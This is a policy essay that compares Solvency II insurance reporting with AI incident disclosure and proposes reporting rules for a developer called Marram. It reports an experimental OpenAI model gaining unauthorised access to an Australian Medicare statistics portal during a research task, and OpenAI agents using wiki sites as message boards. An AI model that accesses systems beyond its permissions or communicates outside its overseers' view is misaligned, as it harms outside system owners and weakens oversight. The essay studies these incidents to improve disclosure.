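The SCR lets a supervisor compare insurers, notice when one becomes weaker, and intervene at a level that everyone knows in advance. AI has no equivalent. Insurers can estimate a one-in-200-year loss from past claims and market prices, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. If a developer published its own estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, the figure would mostly reflect the developer's assumptions.

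Marram should therefore not invent a safety ratio, especially not in the public summary, where readers would take it for something like a solvency ratio. A supervisor could still ask every developer for narrower measures: the rate of unauthorised actions on a common set of tasks, the number of runs, the share of agent activity under monitoring, and the time from an incident to its detection and to the first notice. Developers might train their models to do well on the common tasks, so the supervisor would have to replace them regularly and keep some secret. The detection and notice times are harder to manipulate, although a developer can still dispute when an incident began.

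A fixed list of contents is easier to transfer, but critics could object that it would soon be out of date. In 2026, OpenAI's agents used wiki sites as message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026), and few people listing risks would have thought of that. Long lists also encourage padding, as happened with the old SFCR.

Solvency II's catch-all clause for other material information is a partial remedy. The AI list can also consist of questions that stay useful when the technology changes, such as "Did any agent act outside its permissions, and in how many runs could it have done so?" This question covers the message boards, and the answer would include the number missing from OpenAI's 27 cases. Without a list, Marram could leave out whatever went badly, and the supervisor might not notice.

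### A yearly report and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

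Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

- *19 June, Australian time:* the model accessed the portal.
- *12 August:* by this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after reviewing old test and training runs.
- *10 September:* OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address for security tips from the public.
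- *11 September:* staff at the agency noticed the email.
- *15 September:* they confirmed the vulnerability.

Detecting the incident took up to 54 days, and the company's delay was at least 29 days. After the email, the news took another nine days to pass through the government to the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed its notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Despite the delay, the notice was inaccurate. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but later that month it listed credentials among the things the model had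 accessed, as Anews reports. An earlier notice listing what OpenAI did not yet know would have been more useful.

Counting from 12 August, different reporting rules would have led to the following dates:

| Rule | Due date |
|---|---|
| 72 hours, as New York and Illinois will require | 15 August |
| Five days, as in the EU Code for serious cybersecurity breaches | 17 August |
| 15 days, as in California | 27 August |
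| A quarterly report, five weeks after the quarter ends | 4 November |
| A yearly report, 18 weeks after the year ends | 6 May 2027 |

These rules might not have covered the incident, and none would have required the notice to go to Australia. But they show how poorly yearly reporting suits incidents.

Insurers do not wait for the yearly report either, so this is a weaker argument against the insurance model than it looks. A significant change in risk requires a new ORSA, and a major development requires an updated SFCR. Under Article 138 of the 2009 Directive, an insurer must also inform its supervisor immediately when it observes that it has breached the SCR or risks doing so within three months. It then has two months to submit a recovery plan. OpenAI's handling lacked this separation between the first notice and the full explanation.

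Detection is a bigger difference, because an insurer can recalculate its own funds when markets fall, while OpenAI did not know for weeks that it had anything to report. If a deadline starts when the company learns of an incident, a company that looks less carefully gets more time. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors training in real time and had alerted the New South Wales government to a later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. An AI supervisor should collect detection times from every developer, since a late discovery can do as much harm as a late report.

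OpenAI adopted its own disclosure framework on 16 September. It aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, complex cases, including those that may require notifying a third party, have no fixed deadline. The Medicare incident would probably have been one of these. The first notice should have a deadline however complex the case is, even though an investigation can reasonably take months.

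Marram could adopt a rule that when it finds credible evidence that an agent has entered an outside system without permission, it has 72 hours to inform the system's owner, the AI supervisor and the cybersecurity agency of the country concerned. It would tell them what it knows, what it doesn't know and whom to call, confirm that a person has read the message, and send updates and corrections as it learns more.

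### People who never chose the developer

Policyholders choose their insurer and can use its public report to decide whether to stay. Solvency II also protects people who are not customers, such as a pedestrian injured by an insured driver, but the policyholder part of the SFCR is written for customers. Someone harmed by Marram's agent may never have heard of the company. Neither Services Australia nor the people who ran the German wiki were taking part in OpenAI's test. Information Age reports that by October 2026 OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

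People in this position cannot protect themselves by switching to another developer, and the developer's customers may be content with a product that causes trouble for others. The public reports are therefore more useful for helping people defend themselves and put pressure on the developer and the government than for comparing companies. This changes several things in Marram's two public documents.

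Marram has to judge what is material from the position of anyone it could harm. A weakness that lets an agent overload small websites hardly affects Marram's customers or revenue, but it belongs in both documents. In the United States, listed companies' reports cover the risks that the companies face. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly proposes that AI developers' reports also cover the risks their products pose to society.

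The summary also needs practical information that an insurer would not include. Website owners should learn how to recognise traffic from Marram's agents, what signs of misuse to look for, and how to reach a person at Marram who can stop an agent. Insurers translate the policyholder part on request, but someone who doesn't know that an agent has visited their website won't know to ask for a translation. Marram should therefore publish the summary in the main languages of the countries where its agents are active, and send incident notices in the affected organisation's own language.

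Finally, Marram has to write directly to any affected organisation it can identify, as well as publishing its report, because few webmasters will read the report to find out whether it mentions them. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email. The public report can give the number of organisations Marram informed and how long this took.

### What to copy, adapt or leave out

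| Element of Solvency II | Verdict | Reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Own assessment of risks, as part of business decisions | Copy | Marram can use it before any law requires it |
| Board approval of the reports | Copy | Directors become answerable for what they knew; incident notices are the exception |
| ORSA supervisory report | Adapt | Add the record of the board's challenge and drop the comparison with capital |
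| Regular Supervisory Report | Adapt | Cover models in internal use, unresolved recommendations and past forecasts |
| Quantitative templates | Adapt | Collect test results, monitoring coverage and detection times; renew the tests regularly |
| SCR and solvency ratios | Leave out | No reliable way to calculate an equivalent |
| Professional part of the SFCR | Adapt | Publish every six months, beside an evaluator's report that the board can't edit |
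| Policyholder part of the SFCR | Adapt | Write it for anyone the developer could harm |
| Withheld public information goes to the supervisor | Copy | Closes the gap left by redactions in California |
| Professional secrecy | Adapt | Limit access within government, and never let secrecy delay a warning to those affected |
| Fixed contents with a clause for other material information | Copy | Use questions that stay relevant as models change |
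| Supervisor's powers to intervene | Adapt | Include power over models that the developer uses only internally |
| Yearly cycle | Leave out | Keep it only for the regular supervisory report |
| Immediate notice, with the full explanation later | Copy | Add the affected organisations as recipients |
| Lighter reporting for small firms | Adapt | Judge by what the models can do, because a small company can train a dangerous one |

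Marram could introduce the items marked "copy" without waiting for legislation, though two need an authority willing to receive its confidential reports and notices. The supervisor's powers are the hardest to supply. Without them, the authority would receive Marram's confidential reports, but Marram alone would still decide whether to restrict the agent.
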